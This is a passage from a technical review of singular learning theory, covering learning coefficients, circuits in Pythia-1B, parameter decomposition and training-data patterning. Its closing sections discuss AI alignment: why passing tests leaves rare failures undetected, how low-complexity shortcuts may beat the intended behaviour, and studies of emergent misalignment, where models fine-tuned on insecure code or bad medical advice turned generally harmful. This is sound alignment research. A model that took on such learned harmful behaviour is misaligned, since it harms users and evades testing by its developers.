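| Takes a majority vote | About ab + ac + bc | 3/4 |
| Outputs 1 if an odd number of copies are 1 | About a + b + c | 3/2 |

The second program, a majority vote, fails only after two errors, while the third fails after one error in any copy. Both compute the same function, but with 1,000 examples the leading terms of the free energy favour the majority vote by about 180 to 1. They favour a program that reads only one copy even more, because errors in the other two copies have no effect on it.

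Murfet and Troiani prove more generally that if a program gives the right answer despite any C errors among d possible kinds, and only those kinds can occur, then λ is at most d/(2(C + 1)). For the majority vote, d is 3 and C is 1, so the bound is 3/4, which is the exact value of λ. They don't claim that adding error correction always lowers λ, since the correction can require extra table entries that could also go wrong.

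### What curvature says about a program

They also work out the curvature for a machine that checks whether a string contains the letter A. The table has six rows, and each row allows five misreadings: two wrong symbols, one wrong state and two wrong directions. The program can therefore change in 30 directions. They run the machine for two steps on the six strings A, B, AB, BA, AA and BB.

For each misreading and each string, they count the ways a single occurrence of the misreading can cause a wrong answer. The second derivative of the loss for a pair of misreadings is proportional to the product of their counts, averaged over the strings. If two parts of a program never affect the same input, this product is always zero. A program that handles different inputs with separate sets of rules therefore has blocks of zeros in its Hessian.

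For 24 of the 30 kinds of misreading, a single error never changes the answer. For example, the symbol the machine writes doesn't matter once it has accepted a string. Of the other six kinds, three affect only the string BA. Their counts are multiples of each other, so they produce one curved direction instead of three. The loss is therefore curved in only four of the 30 directions.

Moving along either of the other two flat directions would make one misreading more likely and another less likely. This would require a negative probability, so no actual noisy program can do it. The Hessian therefore slightly overstates how freely this program can vary.

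The paper compares this machine with a second one that computes the same function differently. It compares them for only one kind of misreading, where both have the same curvature. The general formulas, not this comparison, therefore support the claim that programs computing the same function can have different geometry.

The geometry also depends on the universal machine. Someone could build one that recognises part of a program and looks up its output instead of running it. Any structure in the skipped part would then have no effect on the loss. Murfet and Troiani accept this, and think a program's internal structure only makes sense relative to the machine that runs it.

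An earlier paper in this line of work, *Geometry of Program Synthesis* (Clift, Murfet and Wallbridge, 2021), uses the length of the shortest program that computes a function to bound how large λ can be. It also warns that a search for the correct program might get stuck at a simpler one that gives wrong answers.

Part of this certainly applies to neural networks. A wide tanh network can have very different LLCs at weight settings that all compute the zero function, so the posterior can concentrate more around some of these settings than others. The rest is a hypothesis, as Murfet and Troiani say. Changing a weight slightly is not equivalent to misreading an instruction, and no theorem connects the Taylor series of a transformer's loss to its circuits as theirs does for Turing machines.

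### A bracket circuit in Pythia-1B

Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, tested the connection in Pythia-1B, a language model whose developers released 154 checkpoints from its training. The model has 16 layers, each with eight attention heads and one MLP (a block that processes each token's vector separately), for a total of 144 components.

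The task is to close nested brackets of several types. With four types, the finished model ranks the correct closing bracket above all other tokens 59.5% of the time. Most of its errors are opening brackets, which are usually also legal. Among the four closing brackets alone, it ranks the correct one highest 86% of the time.

Ji and colleagues first found the circuit without using any geometry. They ablated each component by setting its output to zero and measured how much the predictions changed. Using further tests, they assigned 26 components to five steps: encoding the tokens, tracking the open brackets, finding the type that has to close next, turning it into a closing bracket, and shaping the final prediction. When they removed the directions that carry the list of open brackets from the components that write it, accuracy fell from 61.4% to 14.8%. Removing the same number of random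 directions left accuracy between 58.4% and 62.6%.

They then measured the loss geometry of each component by changing only that component's weights. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues introduced this component-by-component version of the LLC in 2025, and Ji and colleagues report that it separates the roles of attention heads in models whose mechanisms are known. The loss was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the changed model's predicted probabilities are from the checkpoint's. With this loss, every checkpoint is an exact minimum, where the Hessian equals the Fisher information matrix.

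### Curvature and causal effect

At the final checkpoint, components with higher LLC estimates also tended to have larger ablation effects, with a rank correlation of 0.64. Comparing them over time is harder because many quantities change together during training. Ji and colleagues therefore compared changes between neighbouring checkpoints, controlling for the model's overall loss, the size of its weights and the training step. The table gives the median correlation for three measures. The last column uses the median ablation effect across the model instead of each component's own.

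| Measure of geometry | Component's own effect | Model-wide median effect |
|---|---|---|
| Total curvature (trace of the Fisher matrix) | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Number of constrained directions | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| Curvature when scaling the component's output | 0.97 | 0.12 |

Total curvature correlated positively with causal effect for 97% of the components. But a component's curvature tracked the rest of the model almost as well as it tracked the component itself. The correlation was also only slightly stronger for the 26 circuit components (median 0.56) than for the other 118 (median 0.49). For 82% of the components, curvature tracked their own effect better than a comparison with other components would predict, so the relationship is not entirely shared across the model.

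One reason is that a component's curvature depends on how other components use its output. Ji and colleagues combined weights from neighbouring checkpoints to find the source of each change in total curvature. On average, about 44% came from later components, 35% from earlier ones, and 21% from the component's own weights. A change in a head's curvature is therefore not good evidence that the head itself has changed.

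The third measure follows a component's own effect almost perfectly, which is not very surprising because both come from changing the same output. The measure records the effect of making that output slightly larger or smaller, while ablation reduces it to zero. This makes the measure a good way to predict an ablation from a small intervention, but it doesn't test whether how freely the weights can vary matches the circuit.

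### What the measurements missed

The number of constrained directions is the closest of the three measures to the LLC. It tracked ablation changes fairly well outside the circuit (0.47) but hardly at all inside it (0.09). Ji and colleagues explain that once a circuit component has formed, it grows by strengthening its effect along directions that the loss already constrains. Suppose a model with w = 1 outputs s·w plus Gaussian noise of variance 1. The LLC with respect to w is 1/2 for any s above zero, but setting w to zero changes the predictions by s²/2. Increasing s tenfold therefore makes the effect a hundred times larger without changing the LLC.

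Measuring components one at a time also misses backups. Suppose a model has output a + b − ab, with weights a and b both equal to 1. Setting either weight to zero leaves the output at 1, but setting both to zero makes it 0. Changing one weight alone never affects the output, so each weight has an LLC of zero when measured alone. If the weights change together, by u and v, the loss is u²v² and the LLC is 1/2.

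The eight heads in Pythia's first layer compensate for each other in a similar way. Removing all eight together did far more damage than the sum of the effects of removing each one separately. The sum of their curvatures correlated with the sum of their separate ablation effects (0.71), but not with the effect of removing all eight together (0.03).

The results also depended heavily on the test strings. On brackets in natural text, the correlation at the final checkpoint was 0.16 rather than 0.64. Ji and colleagues had identified the circuit only on artificial strings, so it may not be the one the model uses in ordinary text. They also studied only one model and one artificial task.

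### What standard sampling measured instead

Ji and colleagues also ran the usual sampler, SGLD, on Pythia-1B. With standard settings, it moved each weight by several times its typical size, which changed the model's predictions. When the pull toward the original weights was strong enough to prevent this, the samples no longer depended on the loss. So Ji and colleagues instead drew random changes to the weights and kept only those that preserved the predictions. Among other limits, accuracy could change by at most two percentage points, and no set of weights could move by more than half its typical size.

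The wandering sampler's estimates tracked how much faster or slower than quadratically the loss rises, with a correlation of 0.50, but not total curvature. They also rose as the model learned to represent the distance to the last unmatched opening bracket, with a correlation of 0.46, while none of the local measures tracked this. So an SGLD estimate can change when a model learns something even if it isn't measuring the local learning coefficient (LLC). Published LLC curves for large models are therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers also check how far their samples moved.

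### How much the learning coefficient adds to curvature

Inside the region where predictions stay the same, the loss was almost exactly quadratic. The first correction beyond curvature typically changed the LLC estimate by 0.032%. In this region, the estimate amounts to a soft count of the directions whose curvature exceeds a cutoff.

The count also never converged. Over the finest range of cutoffs that Ji and colleagues tested, making the cutoff ten times smaller increased the count about fourfold. The curvatures have no gap separating constrained directions from free ones. The experiment therefore gives no single LLC for a component, and the features that distinguish Watanabe's theory from ordinary curvature had almost no effect on the estimates.

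This can be true alongside Hoogland and colleagues' finding that the LLC shows stages that don't appear in Hessian statistics, although the two seem to conflict. Two checkpoints can have the same trace and different soft counts, even if the loss is exactly quadratic at both. The LLC estimator can therefore summarize curvature better than the trace does without measuring anything beyond curvature. Hoogland and colleagues' samples may also have travelled far enough for the higher-order terms to matter.

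Ji and colleagues did find some information beyond curvature when they changed two components at once. They measured how much changing one component alters the model's response to changing the other, which the Fisher matrix cannot show. Among 43 pairs in the circuit, this measure correlated with the extra effect of removing both components at 0.14 to 0.16 on three sets of inputs. For 43 comparable pairs outside the circuit, the correlation was 0.05.

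## From 2024: Using degeneracy to find circuits and to choose between them

Ji and colleagues found their bracket circuit by ablating components and used the loss geometry only to check it. Since 2024, other researchers have tried to find circuits from the geometry itself, either by removing weight changes that don't matter or by measuring how the loss responds when the weights and data change. In 2026, Wang and Murfet used such measurements to choose training data that push a network towards one solution rather than another.

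### Describing a network without its free directions

Free directions make a network's weights hard to interpret because the values training reaches are partly arbitrary. In *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) looked for a description of the network that stays the same when the weights move along these directions.

They first needed a way to count the directions. The LLC of the training loss would also count changes that alter the answers to the training inputs but leave the average loss the same. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore use a behavioural loss, which compares a changed network with the original one at w*:

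L_B(w) = average over the training inputs x of ‖f_w(x) − f_w*(x)‖².

This is zero only where the outputs on the training inputs stay the same. As with Furman and Lau's replacement targets, w* is a minimum even if training stopped early. To allow for noise in the weights, the paper also measures degeneracy at a chosen tolerance ε instead of taking the limit. If V(ε) is the volume of weights whose behavioural loss is below ε, the effective parameter count is

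N_eff(ε) = 2 · d ln V(ε) / d ln ε.

For the loss w⁴ + 10⁻⁴·w², this is about 0.5 when ε is 10⁻⁴ and about 1 when ε is 10⁻¹⁰. How to choose ε remains an open problem. The paper suggests that it could be based on the variation between networks trained from different random seeds.

The paper describes several structures inside a network that create free directions. One is a fixed linear relation between the activities of neurons in a layer. If it holds on every training input, the weights into each neuron in the next layer can shift along the relation without changing the network's output on those inputs. A relation in a layer that feeds 100 neurons therefore creates 100 free directions. The two-weight model has one such relation, x₁ − x₂ = 0, and one output, so it has one free direction.

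Later layers can also depend on only part of their input. If they use only the sum of two linear neurons, adding a vector to one neuron's incoming weights and subtracting it from the other's leaves the network's output unchanged. In nonlinear networks, this kind of redundancy guarantees zero curvature, but higher-order terms may still raise the loss.

ReLU neurons that always switch on and off together on the training inputs are redundant too. They are linear while they are on, so one can mix them and adjust their outgoing weights to compensate. A group of ten such neurons can have up to 100 free directions, ten of which come from rescaling single neurons. For example, if every training input is at least 0.5, then ReLU(x) + ReLU(2x − 1) and ReLU(3x − 1) both equal 3x − 1 on the training inputs. At x = 0.25, however, the first network outputs 0.25 and the second outputs 0.

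These changes preserve the outputs only on the training inputs, so a description that ignores the changes can miss what the network does elsewhere. With the weights (5, −4), the output of the two-weight model is 0.5(x₁ + x₂) + 4.5(x₁ − x₂). The second term is zero on every training input, so a description without free directions leaves it out. But on the input (1, −1), this term produces the entire output, which is 9.

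Bushnaq and colleagues expect weight decay to reduce this problem by pushing unneeded weights towards zero, so that the network ignores kinds of variation it never saw in training. Weight decay shrank the unwanted term in the two-weight model, but slowly, so a shorter run would leave more of it.

The paper also argues that degeneracy favours networks made of separate modules. The weights can move along the free directions of two modules at once if the modules don't interact, but with an interaction, moving along one free direction can close off another, as in the loss a²b². The argument is heuristic, and the paper acknowledges that non-modular solutions might be more degenerate for other reasons. The argument leads to a rule for finding modules that measures the strengths of the connections between them on a logarithmic scale and adds them up. With a tolerance of 0.0001, any connection weaker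 than 0.01 counts as zero, and two connections of strength 0.1 count as much as one of strength 1.

The practical proposal is the Interaction Basis, a new set of axes for the activity in each layer. It drops directions that don't vary or that later layers ignore, then turns the remaining axes so that, as far as possible, each one affects few axes in the next layer. A companion paper, *The Local Interaction Basis* (2024), tested a version of this method, which isolated the relevant features in a modular-addition network and a small CIFAR-10 classifier. On the language models Tinystories-1M and GPT2-small, the connections between axes were sometimes sparser than with principal component analysis, but they were still dense, and the features were no easier to interpret.

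One likely reason is that a change of axes cannot produce more features than a layer has dimensions. The polygon networks stored six features in two dimensions, and language models probably do something similar on a much larger scale. If so, removing the free directions is not enough to separate the remaining features.

### Splitting the weights into parts

In 2025, Braun and colleagues introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition, which splits the weights themselves into parts. As Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025) summarise it in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, the parts should add up to the original weights, a few of them should be enough to reproduce the output on any one input, and each should be simpler than the whole network. They also explain that a degenerate network, with many free directions over the whole training distribution,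 should have even more over only some of the inputs.

The weights alone don't determine the right way to split a layer into parts. A layer that doubles each of two inputs can be the sum of a part that doubles x₁ and a part that doubles x₂. It can also be the sum of a part that sends x₁ + x₂ to both outputs and a part that sends x₁ − x₂ to the first output and x₂ − x₁ to the second. If only one input is on at a time, the first split needs one part per example and the second needs two. If the inputs are always equal or opposite, the second split needs only one part per example and the first needs two.

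Chrisman and colleagues use gradients to find the parts. For each input, they use the output on another random input as a reference and compute the gradient of the difference between the two outputs with respect to the weights. They then search for a set of directions in weight space so that each gradient can be approximately reconstructed from a few of them. They tried this on a network much like the polygon networks, with five features in two dimensions. The method found five directions, one for each feature. Moving the weights along one direction mainly affected inputs where its feature was on. The reconstruction error was 19%, which they attribute to interference between features that are on at the same time.

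Each part in Braun and colleagues' method is as large as the whole network, so the method needs a lot of memory and compute. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) instead splits each weight matrix into rank-one matrices, each of which takes the input's component along one direction and outputs a multiple of another direction. A 768-by-3,072 matrix has about 2.4 million weights, but each rank-one part needs only 3,840 numbers. The method can also use more parts than the matrix has rows or columns, which avoids the limit on changes of axes.

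*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) decomposes a four-layer language model with 67 million weights into rank-one parts. A separate network learns to give each part an importance between 0 and 1 at each token. If a part has importance g, scaling it by any factor between g and 1 should leave the model's output almost unchanged. For each token, the method therefore looks for a box of weight settings that contains the original weights and within which the output stays nearly the same.

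The output has to be preserved under every combination of these changes, which catches cases that simpler tests miss. If two neurons cancel each other, removing both has no effect but removing one does, so both count as important. If either of two weights is enough on its own, as in the model a + b − ab, at least one has to count as important. A large model has too many combinations to test them all, so training uses random ones and others that gradient ascent selects to change the output as much as possible.

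Bushnaq and colleagues gave the method 38,912 parts for the model's 24 weight matrices, not counting the matrices that convert tokens to vectors and back. It used 9,972 of them overall and an average of 205 per token. The table shows how well different selections of parts reproduce the model. The last column gives the share of its training that the original model had completed when its loss matched that of the selection.

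| What the model runs on | Loss on held-out text | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts at full strength | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant parts weakened at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only parts with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only parts with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

So about 2% of the parts in use can reproduce much of what the model does at a given token, but with the loss of a much less trained model. A harder test searches for the most damaging combination of supposedly unimportant parts. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 25 after 160, so some of these combinations matter a great deal. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that the decomposition is not robust to the longer search, but they don't think complete robustness is necessarily desirable.

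Other researchers have questioned whether this method works on larger models. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) compared it with their own method on single weight matrices. For each part, they gave a language model four text examples that activated the part and one that activated a different part, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Random guessing would score 0.20.

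| Model | Method of Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) | Method of Cao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.37 | 0.68 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.20 | 0.62 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 0.22 | 0.57 |

Cao and colleagues train each part to switch on together with a feature of the model's internal activity. The parts have to reproduce the output of the matrix they come from. Matching this output instead of the model's final output gives a clearer training signal in a deep model. They decomposed all 72 matrices of GPT-2 small this way, but only one matrix of Qwen-3-8B, which has about 8 billion weights.

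They designed one of the two methods, so an independent comparison would be more convincing. They also dropped the requirement that the output be preserved under any combination of ablations, because it had mixed or harmful effects in their tests. The resulting parts may be easier to interpret, but they give less information about which weight changes the model can tolerate. Both methods learn from ordinary text, so either could overlook a part that, like the term 4.5(x₁ − x₂), matters only on unusual inputs.

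### Measuring how components respond to data

Another way to find structure is to change the mix of training data slightly and see which components become more or less constrained. Baker and colleagues introduced a measure of this in 2025, the susceptibility. Wang and Murfet give the formula for a component and a single token y that follows a context x:

χ = −Cov[L(w) − L(w*), ℓ_xy(w) − L(w)].

Here L is the average loss and ℓ_xy is the loss on that token. The covariance is over weights sampled near w*, much as in an LLC estimate, but in the first term only the component's own weights vary. The posterior weights each setting by exp(−nβL), so adding a little of one token's loss to L makes settings with a high loss on that token less likely. The covariance gives the resulting change in the average of L(w) − L(w*), up to a factor of nβ, so no retraining is necessary.

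For example, suppose a component has a single weight a, and the data has two equally common tokens, A and B. The loss on A is a² and the loss on B doesn't depend on a, so L = a²/2. With nβ = 10 and no tether, a has variance 0.1 and the average loss is 0.05. The susceptibility is −0.005 for A and +0.005 for B, because the data constrains the weight more tightly when A is more common and less tightly when B is.

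The formula is exact only for very small changes. If A's share of the data rises from 50% to 60%, the formula gives a fall in the average of a²/2 from 0.050 to 0.040, while the exact value after the change is 0.042. If A disappears from the data, nothing constrains a and the average grows without limit, but the formula gives 0.100.

Baker and colleagues calculated susceptibilities for the 16 attention heads of the two-layer, 3-million-weight language model that Hoogland and colleagues had used to study stages of training. The results form a table with a row for each head and a column for each token in its context. Principal component analysis finds the patterns that account for most of the variation in this table. According to Wang and Murfet, the second pattern separated the heads of the induction circuit from the others. It also distinguished the tokens that continue a sequence from earlier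 in the text, which is where this circuit is useful. The pattern was consistent across random seeds.

This is a good result for a method that does not use the model's attention patterns, but the signal is small. The second pattern accounts for about 2% of the variation, compared with 96% for the first, and appears clearly only after rescaling each head's values to a common spread. It also reflects a balance between the induction heads, which promote a repeated continuation, and other heads, which suppress it. Researchers already knew about the induction circuit, so finding it confirms the method but doesn't show that it can discover unknown circuits. Gordon and colleagues provided some evidence on that in 2026. Wang and Murfet report that half of the susceptibility clusters they found in Pythia-14M matched features that another interpretability method had found in Pythia-70M.

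Adam and colleagues use a similar calculation to compare inputs. Their loss kernel is the covariance between the losses on two inputs, z and z′, as the weights vary near w*:

K(z, z′) = Cov[ℓ(z; w), ℓ(z′; w)].

If a network uses separate weights for two inputs, the covariance between those inputs should be zero. In a transformer trained on addition and division modulo 97, the inputs formed two main clusters, one for each task, with covariances close to zero between them. Applying the kernel to the image classifier Inception-v1 and 10,000 ImageNet photographs produced a map that separated animals from objects and then finer groups such as dogs and birds, in line with a hand-built hierarchy of English words. Links between images with the same label did not contribute to the map, so the grouping is not just a product of shared labels.

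In principle, the same sampling can reveal inputs whose answers the training data don't determine, but only if someone thinks to include those inputs. Sampling the two-weight model around (0.5, 0.5) with nβ = 10 and γ = 1 raises the average loss on the training inputs only from 0 to 0.05. On the input (1, −1) with a target of 1, the average loss rises from 1 to 3, and the loss on that input has zero covariance with the training losses.

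### Choosing data to change a circuit

If susceptibilities predict how a network's structure responds to data, one can also ask which data would produce a desired structure. Wang and Murfet call this patterning. Let μ be a list of measured quantities, such as the average rise in loss for each component, and let h be a list of weights on different kinds of training example. For small changes,

dμ = χ·dh, and therefore dh = χ⁺·dμ.

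The matrix χ⁺ is the pseudoinverse of χ. There are usually far more kinds of example than measured quantities, so many changes to the data would have the same effect, and the pseudoinverse selects the smallest. Suppose the only measured quantity responds with strength 3 to one kind of example and 4 to another. The smallest change that raises it by 1 is 0.12 more of the first kind and 0.16 more of the second.

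Reweighting the training examples cannot reach every target. In the two-weight model, for example, it cannot make training favor (1, 0) over (0, 1), because every example constrains only w₁ + w₂.

Wang and Murfet first tried to control the induction circuit in the 3-million-weight model. They scored many training tokens on Baker and colleagues' second pattern. They made four versions of the training data, in which the tokens most typical of repeated sequences counted 0, 1, 2 or 4 times as much as usual in the loss. They trained four models on each version.

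With a weight of 0, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. With a weight of 2 or 4, they formed earlier than usual and matched repeated sequences more strongly. Models with normal weights typically had one induction head and sometimes two, while those with a weight of 4 often had three. Changing the weight also affected how the models responded to some other patterns, such as numbers and the ends of words. Models with normal weights had the lowest loss on the original data.

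Anyone who understood the induction circuit could have guessed that removing repeated text would stop it from forming, so the experiment mainly confirms that the susceptibilities identified the right tokens. Brackets are a better test because it is not obvious which strings should favour one rule over the other.

### Choosing between counting and nesting

In Li and colleagues' bracket task, the counting rule and the nesting rule both fit the training data perfectly, so internal model selection should favour the one with the lower LLC. Wang and Murfet therefore looked for training strings that would raise one solution's LLC more than the other's. In a simplified form of their equation, the best change in a string's weight is proportional to the difference between its susceptibilities at the two solutions.

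They measured 1,024 training strings in 30 of Li and colleagues' models, then compared the three models that nested most consistently with the three that nested least. Two kinds of string stood out:

- **Almost nested:** a properly nested string followed by two extra closing brackets, such as `()))`. These had high susceptibilities in nesting models.
- **Almost equal:** a string in which the numbers of opening and closing brackets differ by two and, reading from the left, closing brackets are mostly ahead, such as `))()`. These had high susceptibilities in counting models.

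Both rules reject all of these strings, so adding them gives the network no information about which rule is right. Wang and Murfet generated many more of each kind and replaced some of the original false strings with them. They then trained 100 new models on each dataset and tested them on the omitted strings, where a higher score again means more nesting. They also used 15 of Li and colleagues' models to check how the new datasets changed the LLCs.

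| Training data | Mean accuracy on the omitted strings | Change in LLC |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 | – |
| With "almost nested" strings | 0.004 | Rose for nesting models, hardly changed for counting models |
| With "almost equal" strings | 0.497 | Fell for both, but more for nesting models |

The first intervention worked as the theory predicted. It raised the LLC of the nesting solution, and all 100 new models learned to count. The second moved the models towards nesting, as intended, but for a different reason. Wang and Murfet meant the "almost equal" strings to raise the LLC of the counting solution, but the strings lowered the LLCs of both solutions, which still favoured nesting because its LLC fell further.

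Wang and Murfet suggest that the changes were too large for a formula that assumes tiny ones. This is plausible, since they removed 36,600 of the 100,000 original false strings in the first case and 67,100 in the second. The generated strings also only approximated the change implied by the measurements. Some of the strings that most favoured nesting were true, but these had no obvious common form, so Wang and Murfet copied the false strings that were nearly as extreme.

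The final accuracies are consistent with internal model selection but don't prove it was the cause. Wang and Murfet say the link between the posterior and ordinary training is still a hypothesis. The new strings could also have changed which rule the models learned first. A useful control would add other regular families of strings, chosen without using the susceptibilities. If many of them had as large an effect on the models, the susceptibility measurements would be less important than they seem.

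To choose the strings, Wang and Murfet also needed some models already known to count and some known to nest, which they identified by testing models on the omitted strings. Someone with access to the omitted strings could instead add a few of them to the training data, which would give the two rules different losses. Patterning would be more useful when researchers have examples of good and bad models but cannot train directly on the inputs where the models differ.

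### Cost and larger models

These experiments used small transformers and simple tasks, so they don't show that anyone could steer a large language model this way. Measuring the susceptibilities for the induction experiment took about 7.7 billion forward passes, roughly 500 times as much computation as training the model.

Wang and Murfet expect measurement to take less compute relative to training as models grow. Efficient training of a larger model also uses more data, so training compute grows roughly with the square of the number of weights. The compute needed to measure a fixed set of tokens and components grows only in proportion to the number of weights. On these assumptions, the ratio of measurement compute to training compute would fall from about 500 to about 5 for a model 100 times larger. But the induction experiment needed a score for every token in its training data. If the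 number of scored tokens grew along with the dataset, the ratio would stay near 500. Wang and Murfet propose training a second model to predict the scores instead of measuring each one.

They also mention preliminary measurements of susceptibilities in models with about a billion weights. These measurements may be unreliable, because susceptibilities depend on the same kind of sampling that strayed too far in Ji and colleagues' tests on Pythia-1B.

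The bracket task was also unusually convenient because both solutions were known, both fitted the data perfectly, and training 100 new models took little compute. In a large language model, two ways of doing a task will rarely have exactly the same loss. With a billion examples, a loss difference of about 0.0000002 per example would cancel a difference of 10 in the LLC.

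## From 2025: What degeneracy implies for testing and aligning AI systems

Wang and Murfet could test on the bracket strings omitted from training, but the developers of a general-purpose language model have no list of the situations its training left out. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that this is a problem for AI alignment, which they define as ensuring that an AI system is trying to do what a human wants. Most alignment methods work by choosing training data, such as examples of good answers or people's preferences between two answers. The data shape the model's internal structure only indirectly, and ordinary tests check only how the model behaves.

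### The limits of testing

Written out as numbered premises, their first argument is:

1. Training and tests constrain a model's outputs only on the inputs they cover. This is true by definition, since neither the training loss nor a test score contains a term for any other input.
2. Many weight settings satisfy those constraints equally well. Theorems establish this for networks with spare neurons, and for wide enough smooth networks with more weights than the training data has equations. Symmetries also prove it for transformers, but only for settings that all compute the same function.
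3. Some of these settings compute their answers differently and disagree on other inputs. Researchers have measured this, at nearly equal scores, in BERT, in image classifiers and in small bracket models. For the behaviour that matters to the safety of the largest models, it is a conjecture.
4. The disagreements come from differences in the algorithms and representations inside the models. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues present this as their position, so it is also a conjecture.

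Some researchers conclude that passing tests is not enough to establish how a model will behave in new situations, and that developers therefore also need to study its internal structure.

The claim about tests depends only on the first three premises, and it is hard to dispute. Suppose a model passes 10,000 tests drawn at random from the distribution of its everyday inputs. With 95% confidence, it fails on fewer than about 3 in 10,000 such inputs. But if it always fails in a situation that makes up one in a million inputs, the tests had only a 1% chance of including that situation. If the situation never occurs in that distribution, further tests drawn from it cannot reveal the failure.

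However, we can't infer from this argument how often a model that passes will go wrong. Even when many solutions exist, training may reach only one of them, as happened with weight decay in the two-weight model and the one-layer bracket models. The risk therefore depends on which solutions training tends to reach, and we can't determine that from premises about which solutions fit the data.

The recommendation to study internal structure is weaker. Two models that give different answers must differ somewhere inside, but researchers may not be able to recognise the difference. In the bracket models, some attention heads predicted nesting without causing it.

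### When the intended behaviour is the best solution

Better data could break the tie between solutions, but Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue separately that this might not be enough. Even if the training data specify the intended behaviour so completely that it is the only solution with the lowest loss, a shortcut that gets most cases right has only a slightly higher loss and may have a much lower LLC. By the free energy formula, the posterior then puts more weight on the shortcut until its extra loss, summed over the dataset, exceeds the difference in LLC times ln n.

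For example, suppose the shortcut's LLC is lower by 1,000, and it adds 1 to the loss on each example where it fails. In a dataset of a billion examples, the shortcut is favored until it fails on about 20,700 of them. In a dataset of a trillion, it is favored until it fails on about 27,600. So the size of the dataset matters much less than the number of examples where the shortcut fails. A thousand times more data from the same source would normally contain a thousand times more of these examples, and the intended solution would be favored. If the extra data came almost entirely from situations where the shortcut works, the shortcut would still be favored.

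The argument makes two large assumptions. One is that the formula, which describes a Bayesian posterior, also applies to gradient descent. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues hypothesise that training finds weights the posterior prefers, and that more training steps change which weights it finds in the same way that more examples change which weights the posterior prefers. They cite the regression transformers that moved from a general solution to a memorising one. The polygon networks are evidence against a simple version of the hypothesis, because SGD did not make the main switch that the posterior made.

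The other assumption is that the intended behaviour is more complex than the unintended one. They argue that human values involve many exceptions and fine distinctions, while a rule of thumb needs fewer effective parameters. That is plausible, but they report no measurement of the LLC of either behaviour in a language model. Simplicity can also help, as in the regression transformers, where the simpler solution was the one that worked on new tasks. And when developers fine-tune a model that has already learned much about what people approve of, what matters is how much complexity the intended behaviour adds, which may be small.

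Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues also warn that developers who compress a model to fit on a phone or a robot tend to give up accuracy for lower complexity, which could make the model more likely to take a shortcut.

### Narrow and general misalignment

A language model trained on bad medical advice could learn to give bad advice only about medicine, or it could become harmful in general. Researchers call the second outcome emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when models they had fine-tuned on insecure code began giving harmful answers to unrelated questions.

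*Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, by Soligo, Turner and colleagues, examines why models learn general misalignment when narrow misalignment would fit the data. According to a post on the same work, *narrow misalignment is hard emergent misalignment is easy*, a model fine-tuned on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice gave bad answers to about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones. Mixing in good advice on other subjects didn't produce a useful narrow model. When one example in six was bad medical advice, the model still became generally misaligned. Diluting the bad advice 1 to 12 prevented this, but the model then gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

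What worked was a penalty on any change in the model's predictions on similar questions about other subjects. With this penalty, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions. The researchers then compared the narrow and general solutions in several ways:

- **Efficiency:** They scaled each learned weight change up and down and recorded the loss on the medical data. The general solution reached a lower loss, usually with a smaller weight change.
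- **Stability:** They replaced each weight change x with √(1 − ε²)·x + ε·y, where y is random noise at right angles to x. At every noise level ε, the loss rose more for the narrow solution.
- **Further training:** They removed the penalty and kept training the narrow model on the medical data. It turned into the general one.

These results held for three kinds of weight change, from a single vector added to the model's activity to a set of larger matrices.

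None of these results directly measures degeneracy. The general solution has a lower training loss, which would favour it under gradient descent even if the loss had exactly the same shape around both solutions. Training moves away from the narrow solution once the penalty is removed, so that solution isn't a stable minimum of the ordinary loss. The noise test mixes average steepness with the size of the weight change. If y is as long as x, as the formula suggests, a larger weight change also receives more noise, so the same curvature would raise the loss 2.25 times as much for a change 1.5 times as large. Estimating the LLC at both solutions would be more direct, although the estimate at the narrow one would need that solution's own outputs as targets. Soligo and colleagues say that their measures lack a strong theoretical grounding and that they have not tested whether these measures predict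 how a model will generalise.

It is also odd that a generally harmful model fits the medical data better than one that gives only bad medical advice. In the comments on *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, one of its authors suggested that a narrow model has to recognise medical questions, and that each miss raises its loss sharply. For example, if it misses 2% of them and then gives the expected word a probability of 0.001 instead of 0.5, its average loss on that word rises by about 0.12. A reader doubted that a language model would often fail to recognise medical questions, and the author had not yet tested the explanation.

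### Looking for a flat direction

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) tested for degeneracy directly. If fine-tuning spreads harmful behaviour because the weights can move freely in some direction, the original model's loss should be unusually flat along that direction. Nadaf took the weight directions that three misaligned versions of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct had in common and measured how a loss based on the model's behaviour rises along them, as a power of distance. An exponent of 2 means ordinary curvature, and a higher one means a flatter minimum. The exponent was 2.001, compared with 2.002 for random directions. The same procedure gave 4.00 on an artificial w⁴ loss, so it could have detected a flat direction of that kind.

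The shared directions also had about seven times the total curvature of the random ones. In this model, harmful fine-tuning therefore moved the weights along directions that the original loss constrained more tightly than usual, rather than along flat ones. Nadaf tested only one model, in the region around its original weights, and didn't check whether harmless fine-tuning uses equally steep directions.

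Nadaf favours the explanation that the original model already represents what kind of person is speaking, and the harmful data change that representation. Removing the relevant part of the model's activity throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. But this also removed the bad advice on the training topic, so it may have taken away the model's ability to play any such character.

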